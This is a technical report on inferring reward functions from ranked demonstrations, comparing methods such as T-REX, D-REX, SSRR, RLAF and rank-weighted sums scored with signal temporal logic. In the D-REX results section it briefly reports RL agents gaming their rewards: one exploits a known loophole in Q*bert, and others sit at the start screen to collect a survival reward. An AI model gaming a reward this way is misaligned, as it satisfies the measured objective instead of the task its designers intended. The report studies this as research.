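# Ranking Demonstrations by Return and Combining Their Rewards by Rank

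## Rewards, returns and ranked demonstrations

In learning from demonstrations, an algorithm learns to do a task from recordings of a person or a program attempting it. Robotics is one of its main uses. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give the example of riding a bicycle. A penalty for falling over is easy to write down, but it covers little of what makes a good rider.

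A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the demonstrator's actions. Demonstrations of the same task often differ in quality. A person or a program may be able to rank them from worst to best even when nobody can write down the objective behind the ranking. Methods for ranked demonstrations use this ranking to produce a single reward function, a numerical objective that a standard algorithm can maximise.

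### Markov decision processes and inverse reinforcement learning

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the learner takes action a in state s, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

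The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. For a trajectory τ that runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

J(τ | R) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. For tasks that end, such as a game of chess, a University of Edinburgh lecture on reinforcement learning uses the plain sum (γ = 1). The return of a policy, J(π | R), is the average of J(τ | R) over the trajectories it produces. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) includes the reward function R in the notation this way, which is useful when one trajectory has different returns under different reward functions.

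Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return when the environment supplies the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given an expert's policy π, the task is to find a reward function R such that

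J(π | R) ≥ J(π′ | R) for every policy π′.

In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng added the assumption that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = w · φ(s), so only the weights w have to be found. Much later work keeps this assumption.

The inequality above has too many solutions. If R is zero everywhere, every policy has return zero, so every policy, including the expert's, is optimal. Castro and colleagues recount that Ng and Russell knew many solutions were degenerate and proposed choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This method still takes the expert's behaviour as the standard, and it has no obvious extension to demonstrations from five people, two of whom are clumsy.

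### Why equal treatment fails

The simplest way to use demonstrations of mixed quality is to imitate them all equally. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier until the policy's states and actions resemble those in the data. In their basic forms, both methods give bad actions the same weight as good ones.

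Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, measured the damage on four simulated robots. They created six artificial demonstrators by mixing data from a poor policy and a good policy, both from the same training run, in different proportions. About half of all samples came from the good policy. On Ant, a four-legged walker, GAIL reached an average reward of 1,387 with the whole dataset and 5,660 with the good samples alone. On the other three robots, training on the whole dataset earned only about a quarter to a third of the reward that training on the good samples did. The comparison makes selection look better than it would with only a ranking of whole demonstrations, because the experimenters knew exactly which samples were good and a ranking gives coarser information.

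With human demonstrators the losses are smaller, but replacing poor demonstrations with better ones can make a policy worse. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, cloned the behaviour of four people who had steered a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. The dataset's makers had labelled two of these operators "Better" and two "Worse". With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on the Better operators alone succeeded in 57% of attempts, those trained on the Worse operators alone in 52%, and those trained on an equal mix in 47%. Under the dataset's usual limit of 25 seconds, the mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted from the two groups' separate values.

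Demonstration quality explains only part of the drop in performance. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on data from one Better operator beat policies trained on data from both. Mixing operators who work differently therefore also lowers performance, and ranking demonstrations from worst to best does not correct for that.

One response is to remove the bad demonstrations. According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), the RoboMimic study, the source of Guo and colleagues' data, found that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations can significantly improve the policy. But removal requires a cut-off, and it discards anything the policy could have learned from the failures.

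Inferring a reward first has the same problem. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that IRL typically searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal. If the demonstrator was mediocre, the inferred reward scores mediocre behaviour as near-optimal, and a learner that maximises it will be mediocre too.

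### What a ranking adds

Let τ₁, …, τₘ be m demonstrations in order of quality, with τ₁ the worst and τₘ the best. A reward function R agrees with the ranking if

J(τᵢ | R) < J(τⱼ | R) whenever i < j.

This condition excludes the all-zero reward if even one pair of demonstrations is ranked unequally, since that reward would require 0 < 0. The exclusion depends on the inequality being strict. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) treats the related problem of finding a reward that puts whole policies in a prescribed order. There, the all-zero reward satisfies the constraints when they permit ties, and requiring a small gap between neighbouring policies in the order excludes it.

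Brown and colleagues' paper on automatic ranking extends the claim to every constant reward, which holds for demonstrations of equal length. When lengths differ, a constant reward produces different returns, and these may happen to be in the right order. In the data of Guo and colleagues, a Worse demonstration lasts 1.93 times as long as a Better one on average, so a reward of −1 in every state would, on average, rank the Better operators higher, even though it contains no information about nuts or rods.

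The ranking also provides information about what to avoid. Castro and colleagues show this with a small decision process. From the start state, actions a, b and c lead to three different states. The expert takes a. Under the true reward, b is far worse than c, but the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal this because the expert never takes either. A reward of 1 for the state that a leads to and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal and therefore solves the IRL problem. But if a were blocked, a learner with that reward would have no reason to prefer c to b. If the data also include a demonstration of b and a higher-ranked demonstration of c, any reward consistent with the ranking must give c a higher return than b.

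Castro and colleagues then tested the idea on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows were worth more than odd ones, although the optimal policy did not reveal this. From example policies at four levels of quality, their method recovered the preference for even rows. Its policies did at least 20% better, relative to the optimum, than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which learned from the expert alone. The experiment is limited evidence, though the three-action proof does not depend on it. Castro posted the paper in 2019, essentially unchanged from the version a conference had rejected in 2011, and noted that it lacks some of the results it discusses.

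Mathematical results partly establish how far a ranking narrows the choice of reward. If R(s) = w · φ(s), each ranked pair cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and keeps one side. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more volume of possible weights than knowing the optimal policy does. They also show that randomly drawn cuts shrink the volume exponentially, so removing x per cent of it takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) cuts, or between three and four for 90%. They acknowledge that real rankings do not supply random cuts. For example, five ranked demonstrations form ten pairs, but the four adjacent pairs imply the other six. No ranking fixes the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the order unchanged.

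### Score, induced return, rank and rank weight

Four different numbers can attach to one demonstration, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The score grades the whole demonstration. It may come from a human rating or a formula, and it needs no reward function. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) compute the score from robustness, a signed number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement in a formal language.

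The induced return J(τ | R) is the return of a demonstration τ under an inferred reward function R. It depends on R, whereas the score does not. The two can differ even when the rewards are derived from the score. For a demonstration that meets all requirements, Puranic and colleagues assign rewards that rise in equal steps along the path, with the last state receiving the full score. A demonstration with a score of 1 and nine distinct states then has an undiscounted induced return of 5, and one with the same score and nineteen distinct states has an induced return of 10 (own calculation).

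A demonstration's rank is its position in order of quality, from 1 for the worst to m for the best. Sorting by score gives the ranks but discards the distances between scores. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.90 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, and so do scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.90.

The rank weight is the coefficient a method applies to a demonstration's reward based on its rank. Puranic and colleagues use the rank itself, so the best of five demonstrations counts five times as much as the worst. This ratio is a design choice, because a ranking gives only the order of the demonstrations, not how much better one is than another.

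A reward function has to assign values to states, and none of these numbers does that. Brown and colleagues say of their own method that the learner still has to infer why some trajectories are better than others, even when the ranking comes from numerical scores.

### Two routes from a ranking to a reward

One approach builds a separate reward function, called a component reward, from each demonstration. Puranic and colleagues multiply each component reward by its rank weight, add the results and normalise the sum to get the aggregate reward. The ranking affects the aggregate reward only through these weights, and the addition includes no check that better demonstrations end up with higher induced returns.

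The other route fits one reward function to the ranking directly. In T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), Brown and colleagues train a neural network as the reward function, using a pairwise ranking loss that penalises it for giving the worse of two demonstrations the higher return. No demonstration has its own reward function or weight.

Both routes end with reinforcement learning on the reward they produce.

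### An example with five demonstrations

A small invented example illustrates the difference between the routes. Five people cross a grid from the same start to the same goal in the same number of steps. Each passes once through exactly one of two cells, X or Y. A judge has ranked the five crossings, and each crossing's component reward is 1 on whichever of X or Y it visits and 0 everywhere else.

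| Rank of the demonstration | Cell visited | Component reward on X | Component reward on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | Y | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | X | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | X | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Y | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (worst) | X | 1 | 0 |

Returns are undiscounted, and only cells X and Y can have a nonzero reward. The learner must make the same crossing and choose one of the two cells.

Induced return already fails to follow rank in this example. Under the component reward of the best demonstration, the demonstration with rank 2 has an induced return of 1, the same as the best one, because both go through Y. The demonstration with rank 4 has an induced return of 0. Any other values for X and Y would also give ranks 5 and 2 equal returns, so no reward on these two cells can reproduce the whole ranking, and a method has to choose which parts of the order to preserve. The best and second-worst demonstrations go through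 Y, while more demonstrations go through X, including the second best and the worst.

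## How demonstrations are scored and ranked

In the example of the five crossings, a judge supplied the ranking. In other cases, the ranking may come from the true reward, people's comparisons, the order in which a learner produced its attempts, a formal description of the task, or noise that an algorithm adds on purpose. These sources have different requirements and lead to different errors.

### True returns, human judges and time

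The most accurate ranking sorts demonstrations by their return under the true reward. This requires the reward function that the learner lacks, so it is useful mainly in experiments, where it removes ranking errors and leaves only the errors of the method being tested. Brown and colleagues used such a ranking when they tested T-REX on human demonstrations. A true return measures the quality of one run rather than the overall skill of the person or program that produced it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy in Brown and colleagues' paper on automatic ranking had an average return of 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, so a single run would be weak evidence of how well that policy usually performs.

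A judge can compare two demonstrations without a reward function by watching both and picking the better one. In the T-REX study, six people labeled each pair and the most common answer counted. At that rate, five demonstrations need 60 labels, and a hundred demonstrations, which form 4,950 pairs, need 29,700 (own calculation). Sorting methods can reduce the number of pairs, but judges still find the work tedious and make errors, especially when two demonstrations are about equally good. Majority answers can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Demonstrations in a cycle have no ranks, so a rank-weighted sum can't use these answers, although a method that fits a single reward to pairs still can.

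If the demonstrations come from a program that was learning the task, the order in which it produced them gives an approximate ranking with no extra work, since learners usually improve. This ranking is wrong wherever the learner got worse for a while, and the method doesn't help rank recordings from several different people.

States within a single demonstration can also be ranked by when they occur. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, assume that an expert searching for a clear image generally improves the view, so later states tend to have higher rewards. Their model treats this ordering as probable rather than certain, which allows for temporary setbacks. In a grid world where the demonstrator had to search for the target before approaching it, policies trained on the inferred reward had an average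 return of 7.42, compared with 3.31 for maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats frequently visited states as valuable. When the demonstrators went straight to the target, the two methods performed about equally, with average returns of 9.51 and 9.58.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) rank video frames the same way in *Rank2Reward*, but they assume that the demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress. They found that they had to penalise the robot for leaving the states in the videos, because the learned reward can be far too high elsewhere. Neither method compares whole demonstrations with each other, so neither provides the ranking needed when demonstrations vary in quality.

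### Ranking with an automaton

A formal description of a task can replace the judge. Puranic and colleagues' robustness score is one example. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. In one of their test tasks, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid must find a key, unlock a chest to get a sword, pick up a shield and then defeat a dragon. The automaton moves to a new state each time the agent completes a subgoal in a permitted order. The score of a trajectory τ is

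score(τ) = w_s · N_s(τ) − w_d · d(τ),

where N_s is the number of completed subgoals, d is the distance from the final position to the next subgoal, and w_s and w_d are weights. The method uses the scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better. It then fits a reward function to those preferences.

The two weights can change the order of the trajectories, although Alinejad and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid calibrating rewards by hand. Suppose w_d is 1. One trajectory completes two subgoals and stops six cells from the next, and another completes one subgoal and stops one cell from the next. With w_s = 4, the scores are 2 and 3, so the second trajectory ranks higher despite completing fewer subgoals. With w_s = 13, the scores are 20 and 12, so the first ranks higher. On a 7-by-7 grid the largest distance is 12 cells, so any w_s above 12 ensures that an extra subgoal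 outweighs distance (own calculation). Alinejad and colleagues require only that w_s be much larger than w_d.

A second version gives each move of the automaton a value learned by an agent in an easier version of the task, and adds these values along the trajectory. If the values are positive, the total also grows when the agent lingers. Alinejad and colleagues checked their scores on 200 trajectories of the dragon task and found a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of completed subgoals. The score they name for this check includes that number as a term, so some of the agreement comes from the score's definition. In a more informative check, they started 50 new runs from the endpoint of each of 200 partial trajectories. Runs from endpoints with above-median scores completed the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest.

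The approach needs someone to write the automaton, which Alinejad and colleagues concede is difficult for large environments. Their proof that the final policy is nearly optimal assumes that whenever the automaton ranks one trajectory above another, the higher-ranked trajectory's true return is greater by at least a fixed amount. It also assumes that training on preferences brings learned returns close to true returns, which preferences alone cannot ensure because they do not fix the scale of the reward.

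### D-REX: ranking by injected noise

Brown and colleagues designed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) for demonstrations that nobody has ranked. It works as follows.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, run the cloned policy several times, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε.
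3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more noise, and treat runs at the same level as equal.
4. Fit a reward function to this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

The ranking assumes that the cloned policy is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. If so, features that become more common as noise rises are probably bad, those that become rarer are probably good, and those that stay equally common probably don't matter.

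D-REX ranks the synthetic runs it generates, not the original demonstrations. If five people of different skill supplied the data, the clone blends their behavior, and the noise levels contain no information about who was best. Pan and colleagues therefore describe D-REX as a method for homogeneous demonstrations. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) includes the human demonstrations in the ranking and places all of them above every cloned run. This is risky when the demonstrations vary in quality, because a clone without noise may do better than the least skilled person.

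The theory behind D-REX includes a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the average demonstration. Let R* be the true reward, π* the best policy under it, and J(D | R*) the average true return of the demonstrations. For a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the learner beats the demonstrations if

J(π* | R*) − J(D | R*) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

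Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned policy and π* in the discounted count of any feature. The left side is the gap between the demonstrations' return and the best possible return. If γ = 0.99 and the largest error is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the gap must exceed 2 even if ε_Φ is zero (own calculation). Better demonstrators leave a smaller gap, so the learned reward must be more accurate. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because both sides depend on R*.

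A second theoretical argument supports the noise assumption. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many actions, a run of T steps contains on average T(1 − β(1 − ε)) wrong actions. With T = 1,000 and β = 0.6, that is 400 wrong actions without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1 (own calculation). The derivation assumes that each state has one correct action, that β is the same in every state and that mistakes don't affect later states. It also counts all mistakes equally, though ten harmless ones may reduce the return less than one fall. Brown and colleagues add a bound that allows for compounding mistakes, but it is only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit can rise without the loss itself rising.

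They therefore tested the assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched random play. D-REX then used 100 synthetic runs per task, at 20 noise levels for the robots and five for the games. For the robots, they dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3 because these made training unstable. That left 105 of the 190 possible pairs of levels (own calculation), so the method used noise mainly to make coarse distinctions.

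The table gives true returns. Its last column shows a control in which the agent simply received +1 for every time step.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
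| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks without any human ranking. These results overstate typical performance, because each is the best of three training runs, chosen by true return. The Q*bert agent got its score by exploiting a known loophole in the game. On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, agents rewarded only for survival also beat the best demonstration, so part of D-REX's gain on those games may come from staying alive longer. Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence for D-REX, since an agent can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing.

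In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues also used a little human knowledge by adding four recordings of doing nothing for each game and ranking them below everything else. Without these recordings, some learned reward functions gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents collected it by staying at the start screen.

### Criticism and repair of the noise assumption

A noise level is a number, but D-REX uses only the order of the levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this loses. Take three runs with increasing noise and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the D-REX loss is lowest at

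r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

The formula does not include the noise levels, so runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise lead to the same middle return as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise may hardly matter. The proof lets r₂ vary freely, but a real reward network is more constrained. A run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a run with none, so the network will tend to give both similar returns. The theorem identifies a bias in the loss, but the effect of that bias on a trained network has to be tested by experiment.

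Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls with noise in ten environments. An S-shaped curve fitted the results almost perfectly (average R² of 0.996), while the relationship they attribute to D-REX fitted less well (0.812). The curve differed between environments and policies, so their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates it in each case:

1. Infer an initial reward and policy from the demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own runs.
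2. Add noise to the policy, and compute the return of each noisy run under the initial reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve σ(ε) to these returns as a function of the noise level.
4. Train a new reward function so that the return of each run matches σ(ε), and optimise a policy on it.

The initial reward is reliable mainly for runs that resemble the AIRL policy, so Chen and colleagues also added noise during AIRL training. With this change, the learned returns had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true returns on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. The correlations for D-REX with its original cloned data were 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62.

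Better data accounts for much of this difference. On Hopper, D-REX rose to 0.88 with the improved noisy runs, close to SSRR's 0.94, while SSRR fell to −0.05 with the cloned runs. On the improved data, the choice of loss made a large difference only on Ant (0.97 against 0.20).

Policies trained with SSRR earned 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, the experimenters picked whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, which a user who didn't have the true reward could not do. They also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five demonstrations. Its shots were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and 75% of its strokes succeeded, compared with 20% using AIRL alone. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023)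 still described SSRR as state of the art on continuous control.

SSRR still creates its worse runs with random actions, and its inventors, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, later criticised that too in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021). They point out that noise does little harm while a robot is idle but a lot during a manoeuvre, so two runs with equal noise can differ greatly in quality. Random behaviour is also not the worst possible. A robot cheetah that should run forward will stay roughly in place if it acts at random, but it can do worse by running backward.

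Their alternative was to train several deliberately weakened policies, with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a penalty on the size of the weights. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a final return of 8,022, nearly three times SSRR's. On Ant, all three variants ended near 950, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298, while SSRR reached 3,944. One of the failed Ant variants had a reward whose correlation with the true reward averaged 0.94, so a high correlation on recorded runs does not guarantee a good policy. The policies also did not always follow the intended order of quality. Those with penalty coefficients of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one with a coefficient of 10 acted randomly.

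### The return matrix

The remaining option is to rank demonstrations by their returns under inferred rewards. With m demonstrations and one component reward for each, these returns form an m-by-m matrix G with entries

Gᵢⱼ = J(τᵢ | Rⱼ),

the return of demonstration i under the component reward of demonstration j. For the five crossings, with τ₁ the worst and τ₅ the best according to the judge, the matrix is:

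| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ (through X) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| τ₂ (through Y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| τ₃ (through X) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| τ₄ (through X) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| τ₅ (through Y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries, which give each demonstration's return under its own reward, cannot be used to rank the demonstrations. Here they are all 1, because each reward was built to favour its own demonstration. Even if they differed, the differences would not help, because IRL does not determine the relative scales of the five rewards. For example, multiplying R₁ by ten would raise the worst demonstration's own return to 10 and put it at the top, even though 10R₁ favours exactly the same behaviour as R₁.

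Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because all its entries share one reward and one scale. But columns can rank the demonstrations differently. For example, R₅ puts τ₅ and τ₂ first, and R₄ puts them last. Adding up each row settles these differences by majority. The demonstrations through X get 3 and those through Y get 2, so the worst demonstration ends up above the best. Adding also brings back the scale problem. If R₂ is ten times as large, the rows through Y add up to 11 and those through X still add up to 3 (own calculation).

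### Circular ranking

Even a single reward on a single scale cannot rank demonstrations independently if it was inferred from those same demonstrations. Suppose an algorithm treats the five crossings as equally good and infers a reward of 3 for X and 2 for Y, matching the number of visits to each. Ranking the crossings by this reward puts those through X on top. A second reward fitted to this ranking must also value X above Y, so repeating the process never changes the ranking.

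The loop has converged, but it would also have converged if the first reward had favoured Y. That reward would have put Y at the top of the ranking, and the ranking would have led to another reward that favours Y. Both outcomes are stable, so stability is not evidence that either is right. Repeating the loop only preserves the assumption behind the first inference, which here is that popular cells are good.

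Avoiding this circularity requires information that did not come from the inferred reward. A judge ranking τ₅ above τ₄ would rule out the reward that favours X. But the judge's full ranking also places τ₃ above τ₂, which supports that reward. This conflict would stay hidden if the ranking came from the inferred reward.

SSRR resembles the circular procedure, since it infers a reward, scores runs with it and then fits a second reward. Its outside information is the noise level, which the algorithm sets itself. All runs with the same noise level get the same target, so the initial reward's errors on individual runs tend to cancel out. Systematic errors remain, so if the initial reward wrongly favours erratic behaviour, the curve fitted to its returns will too.

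The dynamic version of RLAF also alternates between improving a policy and improving a reward, but in each round the automaton ranks the new trajectories without using the learned reward. The quality of the result therefore depends on the automaton, which does not change between rounds.

### Length and discounting

Even when everyone agrees on the reward, the order of two demonstrations can depend on how the return is defined. Suppose demonstration A earns 1 in each of 3 steps, and demonstration B earns 0.5 in each of 10 steps (own calculation):

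| Definition | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without discounting | 3 | 5 | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.78 | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 2.44 | 2.23 | A |
| Average per step | 1 | 0.5 | A |

The ranking reverses at a discount factor of about 0.835. Below that value, B ranks lower because its later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for its slow start.

When demonstrations differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change their order. Subtracting 0.3 per step lowers A's undiscounted return to 2.1 and B's to 2.0, so A now ranks above B. If both demonstrations had lasted ten steps, the subtraction would have lowered both returns by 3 and kept the order the same. IRL methods often leave this constant undetermined.

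Whether to score a demonstration by the sum of its rewards or by the average per step depends on why some demonstrations are longer. In many Atari games, a long episode means that the player survived, so the sum rightly gives credit for length. In the nut-placing data of Guo and colleagues, the longer demonstrations came from the weaker operators, so a sum of positive rewards would favour slow work. The average removes the advantage of length, but it can rank a demonstration that stops after one good step above one that finishes the task.

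The definition used for ranking should also match the one used to train the policy. The theory behind D-REX uses discounted returns, while its ranking loss sums undiscounted rewards. A reward fitted this way can correctly place B above A on the plain sum, but a learner that maximises the same reward with γ = 0.8 will prefer A. Alinejad and colleagues avoid this mismatch by discounting in both places.

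## Adding up one reward per demonstration, weighted by rank

Puranic and colleagues build a rank-weighted sum by first scoring the demonstrations against a written specification of the task. The specification does not depend on any inferred reward, so the ranking is not circular.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or speed. Its basic statements are inequalities about one moment, for example "the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least 1". Three operators extend such statements over a stretch of time:

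- G ("always") requires the statement to hold at every step.
- F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one step or more.
- U ("until") requires a second statement to become true at some step, and the first to hold at every step before that.

A formula can also combine statements with "not", "and" and "or".

The robustness of an inequality is its margin, so a distance of 3 satisfies "at least 1" with a robustness of 2. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" and G take the smallest of the values they cover, and "or" and F take the largest. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

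Suppose a path's distances to the nearest obstacle are 3, 2, 2 and 4 cells. Its robustness for "always at least 1" is the smallest distance minus 1, which is 1. A path with distances 2, 1, 0 and 1 runs into an obstacle and has a robustness of −1. For "eventually, the distance to the goal is below 1", a path that reaches the goal has a robustness of 1, and one that stops three cells short has a robustness of −2 (own calculation).

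G keeps only the smallest value, so the score reflects the worst moment of a demonstration, not how long the violation lasted. For example, a path through one obstacle cell has the same robustness as a path through five.

### From requirements to a score

Most tasks have several requirements. Puranic and colleagues divide them into hard requirements, which the robot must always meet, and soft ones, which concern performance and may conflict with each other. In their grid worlds, avoiding obstacles is hard, while reaching the goal and reaching it quickly are soft.

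The user arranges the requirements in a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. An arrow from one requirement to another means that the second depends on the first. The ancestors of a requirement are all those from which a path of arrows leads to it. With n requirements in total, Puranic and colleagues give requirement φ the weight

w(φ) = n − (number of ancestors of φ).

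A softmax function then replaces each weight w with e^w and divides by the sum of these values, so that the weights add up to 1. In the grid task, reaching the goal depends on avoiding obstacles, and speed depends on both. The weights are as follows, with softmax values calculated for this report.

| Requirement | Ancestors | Weight before softmax | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 0 | 3 | 0.665 |
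| Reach the goal | 1 | 2 | 0.245 |
| Reach it quickly | 2 | 1 | 0.090 |

The score of a demonstration τ is the weighted sum of its robustness values ρ:

score(τ) = w₁ρ₁(τ) + w₂ρ₂(τ) + … + wₙρₙ(τ).

The requirements have different units, so Puranic and colleagues suggest first scaling the robustness values to similar ranges, for instance with tanh. A path with scaled values of 0.5, 1 and 0.2 on the three requirements scores 0.60 (own calculation).

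Because of the softmax, each step down a chain of requirements multiplies the weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, so in a chain of ten the first three have 95% of the weight (own calculation). The formula also gives full weight to any requirement without ancestors, even if the user just hasn't connected it to anything. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) illustrates the formula with five requirements whose weights before softmax are 5, 4, 4, 5 and 3. The fourth ties for the highest weight even though it has no arrows in or out.

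A demonstration can violate a hard requirement and still get a positive score, even if that requirement has a heavy weight. In the grid task, a demonstration that clips an obstacle, with a scaled robustness of −0.2, but has the maximum of 1 on the other two requirements scores −0.13 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.20. Puranic and colleagues state that bad demonstrations have negative rewards and always rank below good ones. Under these weights, a score is certain to be negative only if the obstacle robustness is below about −0.5 (own calculation), so the claim depends on how the user scales the values.

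### From scores to one reward

The next step turns each score into a component reward. Puranic and colleagues call a demonstration good if it satisfies every requirement and bad if it violates a hard one.

For a good demonstration with L states, s₁ to s_L, the component reward rises along the path:

Rⱼ(s_l) = (l/L) · score(τⱼ).

States outside the demonstration receive zero. In a bad demonstration, only the states that violate a hard requirement receive the score, which should be negative. All other states receive zero, because a safe part of a failed attempt may also belong to a good path.

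Once the algorithm has sorted the demonstrations by score, the aggregate reward before normalisation is

R(s) = rank(τ₁) · R₁(s) + … + rank(τₘ) · Rₘ(s).

A state that no demonstration visited keeps a reward of zero until normalisation. Puranic and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state. This is true of the scores, which depend on the whole trajectory, but the aggregate reward depends only on the current state.

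The two definitions leave out demonstrations that meet the hard requirements but miss a soft one. The published pseudocode tests only the hard requirements, so it treats an attempt that stops safely short of the goal as good. With scaled robustness values of 0.5 for obstacles and −0.8 for both the goal and speed, such an attempt scores 0.06 (own calculation). Its largest reward then goes to the cell where it stopped. This reward is small, but it draws the learner towards that cell instead of the goal.

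### The five crossings

In the example of the five crossings, the demonstrations with ranks 4, 3 and 1 pass through X and those with ranks 5 and 2 through Y, so the aggregate reward is

R(X) = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and R(Y) = 5 + 2 = 7.

The learner goes through X. Under this reward, the worst demonstration has an induced return of 8 and the best has 7. Equal weights would have given 3 and 2, so weighting by rank reduces X's lead from 50% to 14%.

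A cell's total reward depends on how many demonstrations cross it as well as how good they are. With m demonstrations, the best one gets 2/(m + 1) of the total weight, which is a third with five demonstrations and about 2% with a hundred. A cell that many mediocre demonstrations cross can therefore easily receive more reward than one that only the best crosses.

These component rewards do not depend on the scores. Under Puranic and colleagues' formula, a score counts twice, through both the size of the component reward and the rank. If the five scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the best demonstration contributes 25 times as much as the worst, although its score is only five times as high. The totals become 5.2 for X and 5.8 for Y, so the learner now follows the best demonstration. With scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the ranking is the same, but the totals are 7.3 and 6.7,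 so X again has the higher total (own calculation). The outcome depends on the distances between scores as well as on the ranking.

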